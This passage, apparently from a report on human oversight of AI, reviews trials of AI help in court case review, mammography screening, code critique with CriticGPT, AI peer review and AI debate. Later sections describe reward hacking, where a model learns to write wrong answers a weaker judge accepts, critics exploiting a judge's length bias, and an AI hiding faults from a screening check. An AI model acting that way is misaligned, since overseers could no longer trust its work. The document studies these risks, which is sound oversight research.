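The researchers recruited 66 law students and gave them 80 minutes of training, which they had designed with one of the court's research attorneys. Each student then reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes for each. The researchers randomly assigned which students saw the assistant's recommendations. The two groups worked in separate rooms with the same checklist and files. The analysis used 204 case reviews from each group.

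On the average requirement, students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and took 25.9% less time. Both differences were far larger than chance would explain. Their confidence in their answers rose by only 2.2 points on a 100-point scale, which was not statistically significant, so there is little sign that the tool made them overconfident.

The 5.3-point gain in accuracy can look quite different depending on how it is reported. It is a 6% improvement on the unaided students' accuracy of about 88%, but it also cuts errors by nearly half, from about 12% of decisions to about 6%. Pew reports that the tool can reduce errors by 53% and time by 33%, but these were the best results for single requirements in *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments* (2026), an earlier draft of the paper.

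The next table shows how often each group, and the assistant on its own, agreed with the majority of the three annotators.

| Requirement | Unaided students | Assistant alone | Students with assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date shown, and lawsuit filed in time | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| Balance shown for when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 94% | 95% |
| Debtor's name and last known address shown | 85% | 89% | 92% |
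| Every later owner of the debt shown | 88% | 92% | 93% |
| Document showing that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 96% | 98% |
| Valid sworn declaration | 97% | 98% | 99% |
| Amount requested no higher than in the complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% |
| Average | 88% | 93% | 94% |

The assistant alone beat the unaided students on every requirement, so students using it could have gained most of the 5.3 points by accepting whatever it recommended. The case for keeping a person in the process therefore depends on the last percentage point.

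### The amplification ratio

The researchers measure what the human adds with an amplification ratio. If $T$ is the accuracy of the team, $H$ that of unaided humans and $D$ that of the Default Assistant alone, the ratio is

$$\frac{T - H}{|D - H|}.$$

When the assistant is better than the humans, a ratio of 1 means the team did as well as the assistant alone. A ratio above 1 means the team did better, and a ratio below 1 means the humans lost some of the advantage the assistant offered.

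For the debtor's name and address, the team scored 7 percentage points higher than unaided students, and the assistant alone scored 4 points higher than them. Out of 204 reviews, the team got 15 more right than the unaided students, and the assistant got 8 more right. The published ratio of the two gains is 1.88, calculated before rounding, while the rounded figures give 1.75.

The ratio exceeded 1 on six of the seven requirements, which suggests complementarity, although Worledge and colleagues acknowledge that they did not show the team's lead over the assistant to be statistically significant. The highest ratio, 3.00, is for the document showing that the debtor agreed to the debt, and it compares six extra correct reviews with two. Small changes in the data can also move the ratio a good deal. For ownership of the debt, it rose from 1.00 in the earlier draft, which had 217 reviews per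 group, to 1.38 after the researchers removed some cases, leaving 204.

The answer key adds further uncertainty, because the one-point lead is small compared with the annotators' disagreement over the right answers. Before the majority vote, they agreed on 88% to 100% of cases, depending on the requirement. High agreement is easy to reach when nearly every case passes, so the researchers also calculated Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement expected by chance. It ranged from 0.50 to 0.77 on the five requirements where they could calculate it, which is moderate to substantial agreement.

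### Fewer false alarms, and a few more defects

Accuracy gives equal weight to two different mistakes. If a reviewer misses a defect, someone may lose wages over a debt that the plaintiff never properly proved. Rejecting a valid request delays the plaintiff, and the court may have to review the case again.

The published rates are detailed enough to calculate how many mistakes of each kind went into the averages. Each group made 1,428 decisions across the seven requirements, and 89 of those decisions concerned a real defect.

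| | Unaided students | Students with assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Defects missed, out of 89 | 22 | 14 |
| Valid items rejected, out of 1,339 | 145 | 77 |
| All errors | 167 | 91 |

Of the 76 errors that the assistant's users avoided, 68 were false alarms. Raising fewer false alarms gives reviewers more time for actual defects. But if the purpose of the review is to protect defendants, the benefit is smaller than the total of 76 suggests, because the number of missed defects fell by only eight. Six of those eight involved the requirement that the plaintiff not request more than the complaint asked for. Aided students caught 17 of 18 such defects, compared with 11 of 18 for unaided students. The aided students also rejected more valid requests, so accuracy on this requirement hardly changed.

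Aided students caught 9 of 11 of the most serious defects, those that should have prevented a judgment, and unaided students caught 8 of 11. A difference of one review is weak evidence. On the ownership of the debt, aided and unaided students each missed three defects out of six. The researchers warn that the small number of defects limits what these figures can show.

### When the assistant was wrong

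The assistant made about 106 errors on the same 1,428 decisions. According to Worledge and colleagues, students who saw its recommendations caught most of these errors. But unaided students tended to do slightly better on those items, a pattern consistent with over-reliance. This pattern affected only a few cases for each requirement, and the gains on items where the assistant was right were larger than these losses.

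The students made 91 errors with the assistant's help. If they corrected more than half of its 106 mistakes, at most 52 of their errors came from following it, and the other 39 or more must have come from overruling it when it was right. They therefore made about 15 more correct decisions than the assistant because they made a fairly large number of good corrections and slightly fewer bad ones. To get more from its reviewers, a court would have to help them tell good corrections from bad ones.

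Over-reliance seems milder here than in the tests by Shi and colleagues. One plausible reason is that the answers to the court questions are in a file the reviewer can open. A safer design might leave out the AI's recommendation, since *Human-AI Complementarity* found that showing fact-checkers only the evidence helped when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong.

The results do not separate the assistant's false alarms from the defects it missed, and the missed defects may be much harder to correct. If the assistant wrongly flags a missing date, the reviewer can find the date and dismiss the flag. But a reviewer who doubts a false report that everything is in order must search the file, which is the work the assistant was supposed to save. A busy reviewer will probably skip that search more often than a law student with ten minutes to spend.

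Error rates like these are still useful for deciding where to look. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) argues that people cannot judge how far to rely on legal AI without evidence on how often, how badly and how detectably it fails. Some of that evidence now exists for the Default Assistant, which was wrong about 13% of the time on payment dates and 2% of the time on sworn declarations. A reviewer with only four minutes should therefore spend more of that time on the dates than on the declarations.

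### What the time saving buys

Simple arithmetic shows whether a 25.9% saving is enough for an overloaded court. The calculation is an illustration, not a finding of the study, and assumes 30,000 requests a year.

| Standard of review | Minutes per case | Hours per year |
|---|---|---|
| Court staff now | 4 | 2,000 |
| The careful annotators | 14.1 | 7,050 |
| The annotators' standard, 25.9% faster | 10.4 | about 5,220 |

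In terms of Naito's condition, the load at the annotators' standard is about three and a half times the court's present capacity of 2,000 hours. The assistant would remove 1,830 hours of that load, leaving it at more than two and a half times capacity. A tool would have to save about 72% of the time to bring the load within capacity. If staff kept to four minutes per case instead, the assistant would let them do in that time what now takes about 5.4 minutes.

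The annotators were producing an answer key for research, though, and a court might reasonably accept a lower standard. The students' times are more favourable. The assistant saved them 12.8 seconds per requirement, or 25.9%, which implies that unaided students took about 49 seconds on each requirement, or 5.8 minutes for all seven. With the assistant, they took about 4.3 minutes. At that pace, 30,000 cases would need around 2,140 hours, only slightly more than the court has now. However, about 6% of decisions would be wrong, including roughly one missed defect in every six.

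So the assistant could give the court enough time for a decent review, but not a thorough one, unless the court also hired staff or received fewer requests. The number of collections cases has risen since 2022. The court might also decide to check more, because several of its judges are considering a stricter reading of the rules on hearsay evidence. That would lengthen each review and use up some of the time the assistant saves.

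### From law students to court staff

It is hard to predict whether court staff would gain as much as the students did. Many staff have handled hundreds of cases and received feedback from judges, so they may need less help, or they may be better at noticing when the assistant is wrong. The students were new to the work, but the court is considering giving this review to clerks, and many law graduates take that job.

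The comparison is harder still because the students had ten minutes per case and court staff have about four. The researchers suggest that a shorter limit might lower accuracy more for unaided reviewers, which would increase the assistant's benefit. It might also reduce the time the assistant saves, because both groups could use all the time they had. Reviewers in a hurry might also check fewer citations and follow the assistant more often, including when it was wrong.

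Even the unaided students rejected defective cases much more readily than the court had. They had more time and an explicit checklist, which court staff do not routinely use. The checklist might therefore explain part of any improvement a court sees after it adopts the assistant. A trial in the court could separate the checklist's effect from the AI's by giving one group of staff the checklist without the AI. The trial would be inexpensive, and if the checklist accounted for much of the improvement, the court would have a remedy that requires no AI.

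A four-hour session also cannot reveal habits that take months to form. Staff who find the assistant right on hundreds of cases in a row may stop opening the highlighted pages. The researchers plan a year-long study with the court. Stanford University's August announcement, *AI tools aim to help tenants in eviction court* (2026), describes new funding to pilot the assistant and evaluate it in real courts.

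In *Can AI reduce the work it creates?*, Schwartz (2026), a California judge, supports AI checks of default requests because so much of the work is structured, but warns that a court-wide tool can repeat a mistake far more consistently than a single judge would. The Stanford team tested for one such mistake by running 155 cases through the assistant eight times each, with defendants' names that suggested different races and genders. Average accuracy differed by less than one percentage point between groups. The team did not test whether other details, such as addresses, affect the recommendations.

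The filings in this study came from debt buyers, not from an AI system under supervision. Each claim is judged on a fixed file, and the law lists what that file must contain. Someone who supervises an AI agent may have no such list and may not know which records matter. Debt buyers also had no chance to adapt to the assistant, because the students reviewed cases filed in 2023 and 2024. They could adapt if courts adopt such tools. Schwartz proposes giving lawyers a similar checker to use before filing, which would help honest plaintiffs correct their mistakes. A less honest plaintiff could use it to revise a weak filing until it passed the check. The assistant compares a claim with the documents in the file, so it could not detect a false figure that appeared consistently in all of them.

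## Radiologists reading mammograms with AI

The court experiment could not show whether its gains would hold in a working court. Breast screening offers better evidence on whether such gains hold in everyday practice, because radiologists in Sweden used AI on their ordinary caseload for 20 months in a randomized trial of more than 100,000 women.

In a screening programme, healthy women have breast X-rays, called mammograms, every year or two. A radiologist either clears the woman or recalls her for further tests. Screening finds cancer in about five of every thousand women. In Europe, two radiologists usually read each mammogram, because the second catches some cancers the first misses. But many countries are short of radiologists.

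### Computer-aided detection

Computer-aided detection (CAD), the first software to help radiologists read mammograms, did not do well. It marks suspicious spots for the radiologist to consider. The US Food and Drug Administration approved it in 1998, and Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans, raised its payments for CAD in 2002. By 2008, radiologists were using it on 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms, although there was little evidence that it helped in ordinary clinics.

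Fenton, Taplin and colleagues (2007), in *Influence of computer-aided detection on performance of screening mammography*, studied 429,345 mammograms from 43 facilities in three states. Seven of the facilities adopted computer-aided detection during the study. Afterwards, their specificity, the share of women without cancer whom the radiologists correctly cleared, fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, and biopsies rose by almost 20%. The cancer detection rate hardly changed, going from 4.15 to 4.20 per thousand mammograms.

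False alarms were a large part of the problem. For every real cancer that the software marked, a radiologist had to consider about 2,000 false marks, according to the US National Institutes of Health release *Computer-Aided Detection Reduces the Accuracy of Mammograms* (2007). For each extra woman diagnosed because of the software, radiologists recalled 156 others needlessly.

Later data made it harder to attribute these results to the film images and inexperienced users of CAD's early years. Between 2003 and 2009, 271 American radiologists read 495,818 digital mammograms with CAD and 129,807 without it. Their sensitivity, the share of cancers they caught, was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without, a difference that chance could explain. Excluding each radiologist's first year with the software did not change this finding.

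Among the 107 radiologists who read mammograms both with and without CAD, sensitivity was 83.3% with it and 89.6% without it. This is a subgroup result, and clinics may have used CAD on harder images, so it does not prove that the software made anyone worse. But CAD could plausibly have done so by causing errors of omission. In an earlier reading experiment, radiologists were less likely to judge certain visible lesions abnormal when CAD had not marked them.

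AuntMinnie's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity*, a 2008 trade-press report, describes more favourable evidence from a radiologist named Gromet, whose research found that CAD raised a single reader's sensitivity with only a small increase in recalls. Gromet argued that most American practices could not afford a second reader. So part of the disagreement was about what the software should replace. Even if it adds little to a good process, it may still be a decent substitute for an expensive part of that process, such as the second reader.

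### How the Swedish trial divided the work

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial tested a substitute of this kind. It randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites in southwest Sweden either to AI-supported reading or to the usual reading by two radiologists without AI. The AI was Transpara, a commercial system trained partly on cancers that were visible in earlier mammograms but that radiologists had missed. This training should help the software catch some of the cancers people overlook, which should reduce the errors they share.

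The procedure ran as follows.

1. Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10.
2. One radiologist read examinations with scores from 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10.
3. The radiologist could see the score from the start but first read the image without any marks. For scores of 8 and above, the radiologist then turned on marks that showed suspicious areas.
4. The radiologist decided whether to recall the woman, and could send a difficult case to a meeting of two radiologists. For the 1% of examinations with the highest risk, the instruction was to recall unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

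A human therefore read every image, which made the procedure more cautious than the confidence-based routing that researchers have tried in fact-checking, where the AI settles some items alone. The procedure also restricted the marks to about 30% of examinations, which spared radiologists many of the false marks that had made CAD tiresome.

The next table shows how well the scores separated the women. It comes from *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*, a safety analysis of the first 80,000 participants that Lång, Josefsson and colleagues carried out while the trial was still running.

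| Risk score | Radiologists | Women | Cancers found | Women screened per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | 30,464 | 6 | about 5,000 |
| 8–9 | One | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | Two | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

Lång and colleagues deliberately showed radiologists the AI's risk scores, to "take advantage of the bias introduced by AI". They hoped the radiologists would dismiss more harmless findings in low-scoring mammograms and look harder at high-scoring ones.

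Some influence of this kind is reasonable. Suppose a radiologist sees the same shadow in two women's mammograms, and such shadows are ten times as common in women with cancer as in women without it. At the cancer rates in the table, the chance of cancer is about 0.2% for a woman with a score between 1 and 7 and about 44% for a woman with a score of 10, so it would be strange to treat them alike. But this calculation assumes that the score and the shadow are independent. Both come from the same image, so the radiologist may count the same evidence twice, or miss a tumour for the same reason the software did.

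### More cancers found with fewer readings

The results for the whole trial were good. In *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) compared the findings from the two groups' readings.

| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
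| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False positives (recalled, no cancer) | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Cancer detection rose by 29% (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%), and false positives barely changed. The number of readings fell by 44.2%, almost entirely because one radiologist instead of two read most women's mammograms. Nobody measured whether each reading took more or less time.

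The number of cancers found at screening doesn't show how many were missed, and the obvious danger of dropping a reader is that more will be. Many missed cancers show up later as interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*, report 1.55 interval cancers per thousand women with AI (82 in total) and 1.76 without (93).

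Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* presents this as fewer missed cancers, which is a little too strong. The confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the AI procedure if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, which they narrowly did. The result is good evidence that one radiologist with AI misses about as few cancers as two without it, but it doesn't establish that the AI group missed fewer.

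Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, a larger difference than chance would readily explain. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the number found at screening or in the interval (338 of 420 with AI, 262 of 355 without). Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of cancers, yet doctors diagnosed 65 more in the AI group. Unless chance explains the gap, the group without AI probably had about that many cancers still undiagnosed after two years.

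Some of those may become dangerous later, in which case finding them early helps. Others might never have harmed the woman, in which case her treatment was unnecessary. Hernström and colleagues' results are somewhat reassuring, because most of the extra cancers were small invasive ones that had not spread to the lymph nodes. The least aggressive cancers confined to the milk ducts did not increase, with three in each group. Later screening rounds should show how many of the early finds mattered.

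The large overall improvement may also hide a weakness. Radiologists found 31 invasive lobular cancers with AI and 40 without it, though this difference could easily be due to chance. These tumours can look subtle on a mammogram and are more likely than most to appear between screenings.

MASAI had no group in which the AI decided alone, so it cannot show whether radiologists using the AI did better than the AI would have by itself. The radiologists clearly filtered the AI's warnings. In the safety analysis, they recalled 416 of the 2,875 women with an AI score of 10, and half of those recalled had cancer. Recalling all 2,875 would have meant about seven times as many recalls in this group. But a stricter threshold, which the trial did not test, might have removed many of the same false alarms without a radiologist.

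### Other ways to bring the AI in

MASAI's gain was unusually large. Hernström and colleagues compare it with two earlier studies, in Sweden and Hungary, in which adding AI to the readings raised detection by only 4% to 5%. They suggest that two things may explain part of the difference: the studies used different software, and MASAI's radiologists could see the AI's scores and marks while reading.

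*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, which kept the AI's results from the radiologists. The AI acted as an independent third reader and could send an examination to a consensus meeting even if both radiologists had cleared it. This design protects the first two opinions from automation bias, but the AI can't direct a radiologist's attention to a faint spot, and the design saves no readings.

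Detection also rose with AI in screening programmes that did not randomly assign women, as it did in MASAI. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, lists two such studies, with increases of 17% and 18%. These comparisons are weaker evidence because the women or the radiologists may have differed in other ways, but they make it less likely that MASAI's result was a fluke of one Swedish hospital.

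### Radiologists shown wrong ratings

A laboratory experiment with radiologists had much less encouraging results. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. For each image, the radiologists saw a rating that supposedly came from an AI. These ratings were correct for the first 10 images and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

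| Experience | Radiologists | Correct when the "AI" was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced group had practised for more than 15 years on average, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a release from the Radiological Society of North America. Experience helped a good deal, although a group of five is too small to show how much. These radiologists were still wrong on more than half of the images where the AI made a bad suggestion.

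A reader who accepted every suggestion in the main set would have been right on 28 of 40 images, or 70%. If the rates in the table applied there, the inexperienced radiologists scored about 62%, the moderately experienced 64% and the very experienced 71%. On those figures, the first two groups did worse than the fake AI because they followed many of its errors and overruled it fairly often when it was right.

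Like the first trial of physicians misled by chatbot advice, the experiment had no group that worked without suggestions. Some images might have been hard for anyone to rate. A wrong BI-RADS rating does not always change what happens to the patient. The test was also rather harsh, because readers could come to trust the tool during its perfect start, before it erred on 30% of images.

MASAI does not refute this experiment, because it measured the overall effect of using a fairly accurate tool, including its mistakes, while Dratsch and colleagues measured what radiologists do when the advice is wrong. A tool that is seldom wrong can improve overall results even if radiologists follow nearly all of its errors. The six cancers found among 30,464 women with low scores can't show how many more a less trusting reader would have caught.

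The form of the advice may matter too. In Dratsch's study, radiologists saw a proposed answer to the exact question they had to decide. Those in MASAI saw a risk score, which they could use to judge how carefully to look, and they read the image before turning on the AI's marks. Most of the MASAI radiologists also had more than five years' experience of screening. These features of MASAI probably reduced over-reliance, but no trial has compared them directly, so nobody knows which ones made a difference.

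### Loss of skill

Over-reliance affects radiologists' readings while they are using AI. Loss of skill would show when they read without it, and would also make them worse at noticing the AI's mistakes. Lång and colleagues warn that over-reliance could grow as AI proves itself safe, so good results in the first year or two might not last.

The best-known evidence on lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, support for AI's benefit is strongest in colonoscopy and breast screening. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń and colleagues studied examinations done without AI by 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced it in late 2021. The doctors found at least one adenoma in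 28.4% of these unaided examinations in the three months before AI was introduced, and in 22.4% in the three months after.

A fall of six percentage points is worrying, but the study only compared results before and after centres adopted AI. It had no comparison group of centres that never adopted it, and the patients in the two periods may have differed. Sceptics also pointed to workload, since the study counted 795 examinations before the change and 1,382 afterwards, with and without AI. Tired or hurried doctors would find fewer adenomas whatever software they used. Lost skill may not be the whole explanation, because even with the AI on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, which was below their unaided rate a few months earlier. Either the loss of skill outweighed the AI's help, or something else had changed.

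The MASAI trial provides an indirect check on whether using AI weakens radiologists' unaided reading. The same 16 radiologists read for both groups, and each rolled a die before a session to decide which group to read. If using AI had weakened their unaided reading, detection in the group without AI would have fallen, and the trial would have exaggerated the AI's benefit. That group's detection rate was 5.0 per thousand, and the planners had expected about 5 based on the programme's recent record. These figures show no sign of a loss, though a small one could go unnoticed. Rolling the die also kept the radiologists practising without AI in about half of their sessions. Radiologists at a clinic that used AI for every woman would lose that practice unless the clinic set aside some images for unaided reading.

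### Why screening suits AI help

Mammogram screening is a nearly ideal setting for AI assistance, but the reasons apply only partly to supervising advanced AI.

The screening task in MASAI was stable. Radiologists looked at the same standard views from one make of machine and answered the same question each time, and the trial used one version of Transpara throughout. Overseeing an AI agent can be less stable, because the agent may write software and negotiate a purchase on the same day, and its developer may replace the underlying model within months. Some narrow oversight jobs, such as checking whether an agent tried to open a forbidden file, are stable enough to resemble screening.

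Radiologists can also learn later whether they were right. A biopsy shows whether a recalled woman has cancer, and a cancer registry records many of the tumours that screening missed. Radiologists can then return to the old image and learn from it. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025) reports such a review of 119 interval cancers from a Swiss programme, which found visible signs of cancer in 37 of the earlier mammograms. Supervisors of AI get similar feedback when a program crashes or a customer complains. They may never get it when an AI gives subtly bad advice on a question nobody can check, or hides what it did.

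Even in screening, outcome data take years to arrive. Women entered MASAI in 2021 and 2022, and the interval-cancer results appeared in January 2026. The researchers sensibly plan to keep the mammograms to test newer software on them, but stored images can test only the software. Learning how radiologists behave with a new version requires having radiologists use it.

Hospitals can measure error rates because they eventually learn which readings were wrong, but measuring rare errors takes enormous samples. MASAI needed 100,000 women to rule out a 20% rise in an outcome that affects fewer than two in a thousand. AI developers can run a model through 100,000 test cases far more cheaply than Sweden can screen 100,000 women. But they still need to know the right answer in each case, and the tests must resemble real use, which nobody can be sure of for a failure that has never occurred.

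The last condition is the most likely to fail. Tumours do not change their appearance in response to the software, so a low score continues to indicate roughly the same risk of cancer as it did in past data, as long as the patients and machines stay similar. But if an AI system learned to hide its faults from the check, the faults would end up among the items with low scores. A procedure like MASAI's would send those items to a single reader, who would know from the score that there is probably nothing to find.

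## AI critics and AI debate

The software that helped the Swedish radiologists could give a score and mark a spot on an image. An AI critic can also explain what is wrong with a piece of work, but a bad explanation can lead the reviewer to make a mistake.

### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

In 2024 OpenAI built CriticGPT, an AI critic based on GPT-4, to find faults in code that ChatGPT had written. Paid contractors, whose ratings OpenAI used to train ChatGPT, did not catch all of these faults. CriticGPT is now several model generations old, but OpenAI's experiment with it is still useful because it compared the critic alone, the contractors alone, and the two together.

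McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, describe the training, which went roughly as follows.

1. A contractor took a program that ChatGPT had written, inserted a subtle bug, and described it as if they had found it while reviewing the code.
2. The contractor ran an existing critic on the program to confirm that it missed the bug in at least one of three attempts.
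3. The contractor ranked several AI critiques of the altered program, along with their own description of the bug.
4. OpenAI trained a second model, called a reward model, to predict these rankings.
5. OpenAI trained the critic to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

The inserted bugs made the rankings more trustworthy, because someone who has just inserted a bug knows what a good critique should mention. Someone reading a critique of an ordinary program may not know whether it is right or what it leaves out. Critics that OpenAI trained without inserted bugs did much worse.

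The researchers then tested CriticGPT on newly inserted bugs and on natural ones, which ChatGPT had produced by itself. Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT, when asked for a critique, caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than contractors did. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program. McAleese and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to shorter reviews, and after that to gaps in the contractors' knowledge, for example of particular Python libraries. On natural bugs, raters who did not know who had written each critique preferred the AI's to the human's 63% of the time.

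Contractors had inserted the bugs in one set and had already caught the natural bugs in the other, so neither set could include a fault that no person had noticed. Overseers most need help with these unnoticed faults.

Another test came closer to that situation. CriticGPT reviewed answers, most of them not code, that a contractor had rated "flawless". Where it reported a problem, contractors looked at the answer again with the critique in front of them, and in 24% of cases they lowered the rating substantially. When a second contractor rated flawless answers without a critique, the figure was 6%. The comparison somewhat overstates the critic's advantage, because the 24% covers only answers where it had reported a problem, and the critique may have swayed some contractors. The critic probably found real faults that people had missed, but about three quarters of its complaints did not lead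 to a much lower rating.

### What the human added to the critic

In the team condition, contractors edited a critique that CriticGPT had written. They often deleted its comments or kept them unchanged, but less often added their own. The finished critiques were much more comprehensive than those of contractors working alone. OpenAI reports that a second contractor preferred the team's critique to an unaided person's more than 60% of the time.

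The team found about as many bugs as the critic alone and made fewer false or trivial complaints, so the human worked as a filter. In terms of the two-check formula, the contractors must have missed nearly all the bugs that CriticGPT missed.

The set-up may have encouraged this, because a person given a finished list will naturally go through it. The radiologists in the Swedish trial, by contrast, read each image before turning on the AI's marks. McAleese and colleagues did not test whether contractors would have found more by reading the code first.

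Filtering is still worth something, because critics invent bugs. The more claims a critique makes, the more likely it is to include the real bug, and the more likely it is to include an imaginary one. OpenAI could adjust this balance by generating 28 candidate critiques for each program and choosing the one with the highest value of

$$r + \lambda n,$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score, $n$ is the number of passages the critique comments on, and $\lambda$ is a setting. A larger $\lambda$ favours longer critiques, which catch more bugs and contain more false alarms. At any given rate of false alarms, the teams were more comprehensive than the critic alone could be. McAleese and colleagues did not know which setting would be best for training ChatGPT. For an overseer, it depends on the cost of a missed bug and on how long it takes to dismiss a false one.

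The programs in these tests were short, and each bug was usually easy to point to. The tests did not include faults spread over many lines or programs with many files.

### AI reviewers of scientific papers

*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) describes two large trials of AI critics in peer review at AI conferences. In a study of more than 20,000 reviews at ICLR 2025, an AI agent gave reviewers feedback on their reviews, and 27% of the reviewers who received feedback changed what they had written. At AAAI 2026, the organisers supplied complete AI reviews alongside the human ones. Survey participants preferred the AI reviews on six of nine criteria, including finding technical errors and raising points that nobody had considered. But they also thought the AI reviews were more likely to dwell on minor issues and to make technical errors.

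CriticGPT had much the same strengths and weaknesses two years earlier. Neither result shows how many real faults the AI helped people catch, because a review can change without improving.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) had 45 scientists assess human and AI reviews of papers from Nature-family journals. Several praised the AI reviewers for going through a paper's code and finding discrepancies with the text. A busy human reviewer may well skip this, so here the AI seems to have added a check that would not otherwise have happened.

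AI reviewers are also easy to influence. Baumann and colleagues gave a language model each paper with an AI review of it and asked for a rewrite. AI reviewers scored the rewritten papers 0.45 points higher on average, although the science had not improved. An author needs no special skill to do this and may not regard it as cheating.

### Debate before a weaker judge

Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018. Two equally capable models argue for opposite answers before a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model. Debate is meant to make a false answer harder to defend, because an equally able opponent is looking for the flaw. The judge would then need to understand only the point that decides the dispute.

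Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single model argues for one answer. Consultancy is a fairly weak baseline because researchers assign the model the wrong answer half the time, which makes it a much less reliable adviser than a real AI system would normally be.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises the earlier experiments, which had mixed results. Short debates about a story did not help judges answer questions about it. Michael and colleagues (2023) then let the debaters read a text that the judge could not see, and debate worked better than consultancy. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that language models debating in this setup could also help weaker judges, and that making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate. This last result is encouraging because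 it suggests that persuasive skill can help the debater arguing for the truth more than it helps the opponent.

These successes depended on the debaters knowing something the judge did not. When researchers removed the hidden text, debate did not consistently beat asking the judge directly. A later study found that debate helped only if the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

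Advanced AI will probably meet that condition, but a hidden text is a poor stand-in for superior reasoning, as the Google DeepMind researchers warned. A short quotation can settle a dispute about a text, but a long chain of reasoning may contain no short passage that is as decisive.

### People and models as judges

Carro and colleagues ran new experiments with 507 people and no hidden text. The questions concerned scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. They grouped judges by whether their initial belief about the subject was true or false, as Rahman and colleagues (2025) had done when studying how prior beliefs affect debate. For example, a judge might start out believing that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Each judge chose between two statements, read a debate in which Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, and chose again.

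Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. With a single adviser, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance. Carro and colleagues conclude that debate is a viable path for human oversight.

The evidence for that is weaker than the 16-point gain suggests. The percentages imply that 53 of 92 judges were right after the debate. Coin tosses would have given 46 right answers on average, and 53 or more about 9% of the time. More than half of the gain therefore brought misinformed judges up to the level of guessing. The judges also finished about nine points ahead of the single-adviser group, but in groups of this size that could be chance too.

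Other results were more promising. When the researchers combined several people's judgments after a debate, giving more weight to confident ones, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. In a pooled sample, people reported a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 in 28% of judgments, and those judgments were right 75% of the time. An organisation could use reported confidence to decide which debates need a second look. Letting people discuss the debate with each other did not improve accuracy.

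Models were less dependable judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, but the fall was not statistically significant. Both models already knew most of the answers, so neither result is strong evidence about how debate affects judges who don't.

Debate would probably work less well as the gap in ability between judge and debaters grows. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a 2025 comparison of four oversight games, in which debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability. In all four games, the success rate fell as the supervised system became stronger.

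### When the debaters train against the judge

In most of these experiments, the models had no chance to learn what would fool the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) gave a Google model that chance by training it on mathematics problems with a weaker Google model as the judge. The researchers knew the right answers, so they could see when the judge was wrong.

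In the simpler version, one model wrote a solution and received a reward if the judge accepted it. The reward kept rising during training, but the solutions eventually became less accurate. The model was learning to write wrong solutions that the judge would accept, a problem known as reward hacking.

In the debate version, a copy of the model criticised each solution before the judge voted on it eight times. If the solution won six votes, its writer received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The judge remained reliable for much longer than it did without a critic. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded the model directly for correct answers. It then stayed near its peak, which matters more than the two-point gain because a developer who has no answer key cannot tell when to stop training.

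The result depended on a word limit. In preliminary runs without one, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long answers. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but also stopped the critic from explaining complicated faults properly. Kenton and colleagues think that training with debate will probably teach models to exploit the judge unless developers restrict the players.

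This is direct evidence that a supervised system can adapt to the check, and that the critic can too. The judge was a model throughout, so the experiment does not show which of a human judge's weaknesses the debaters would have found.

### Mistakes that models share

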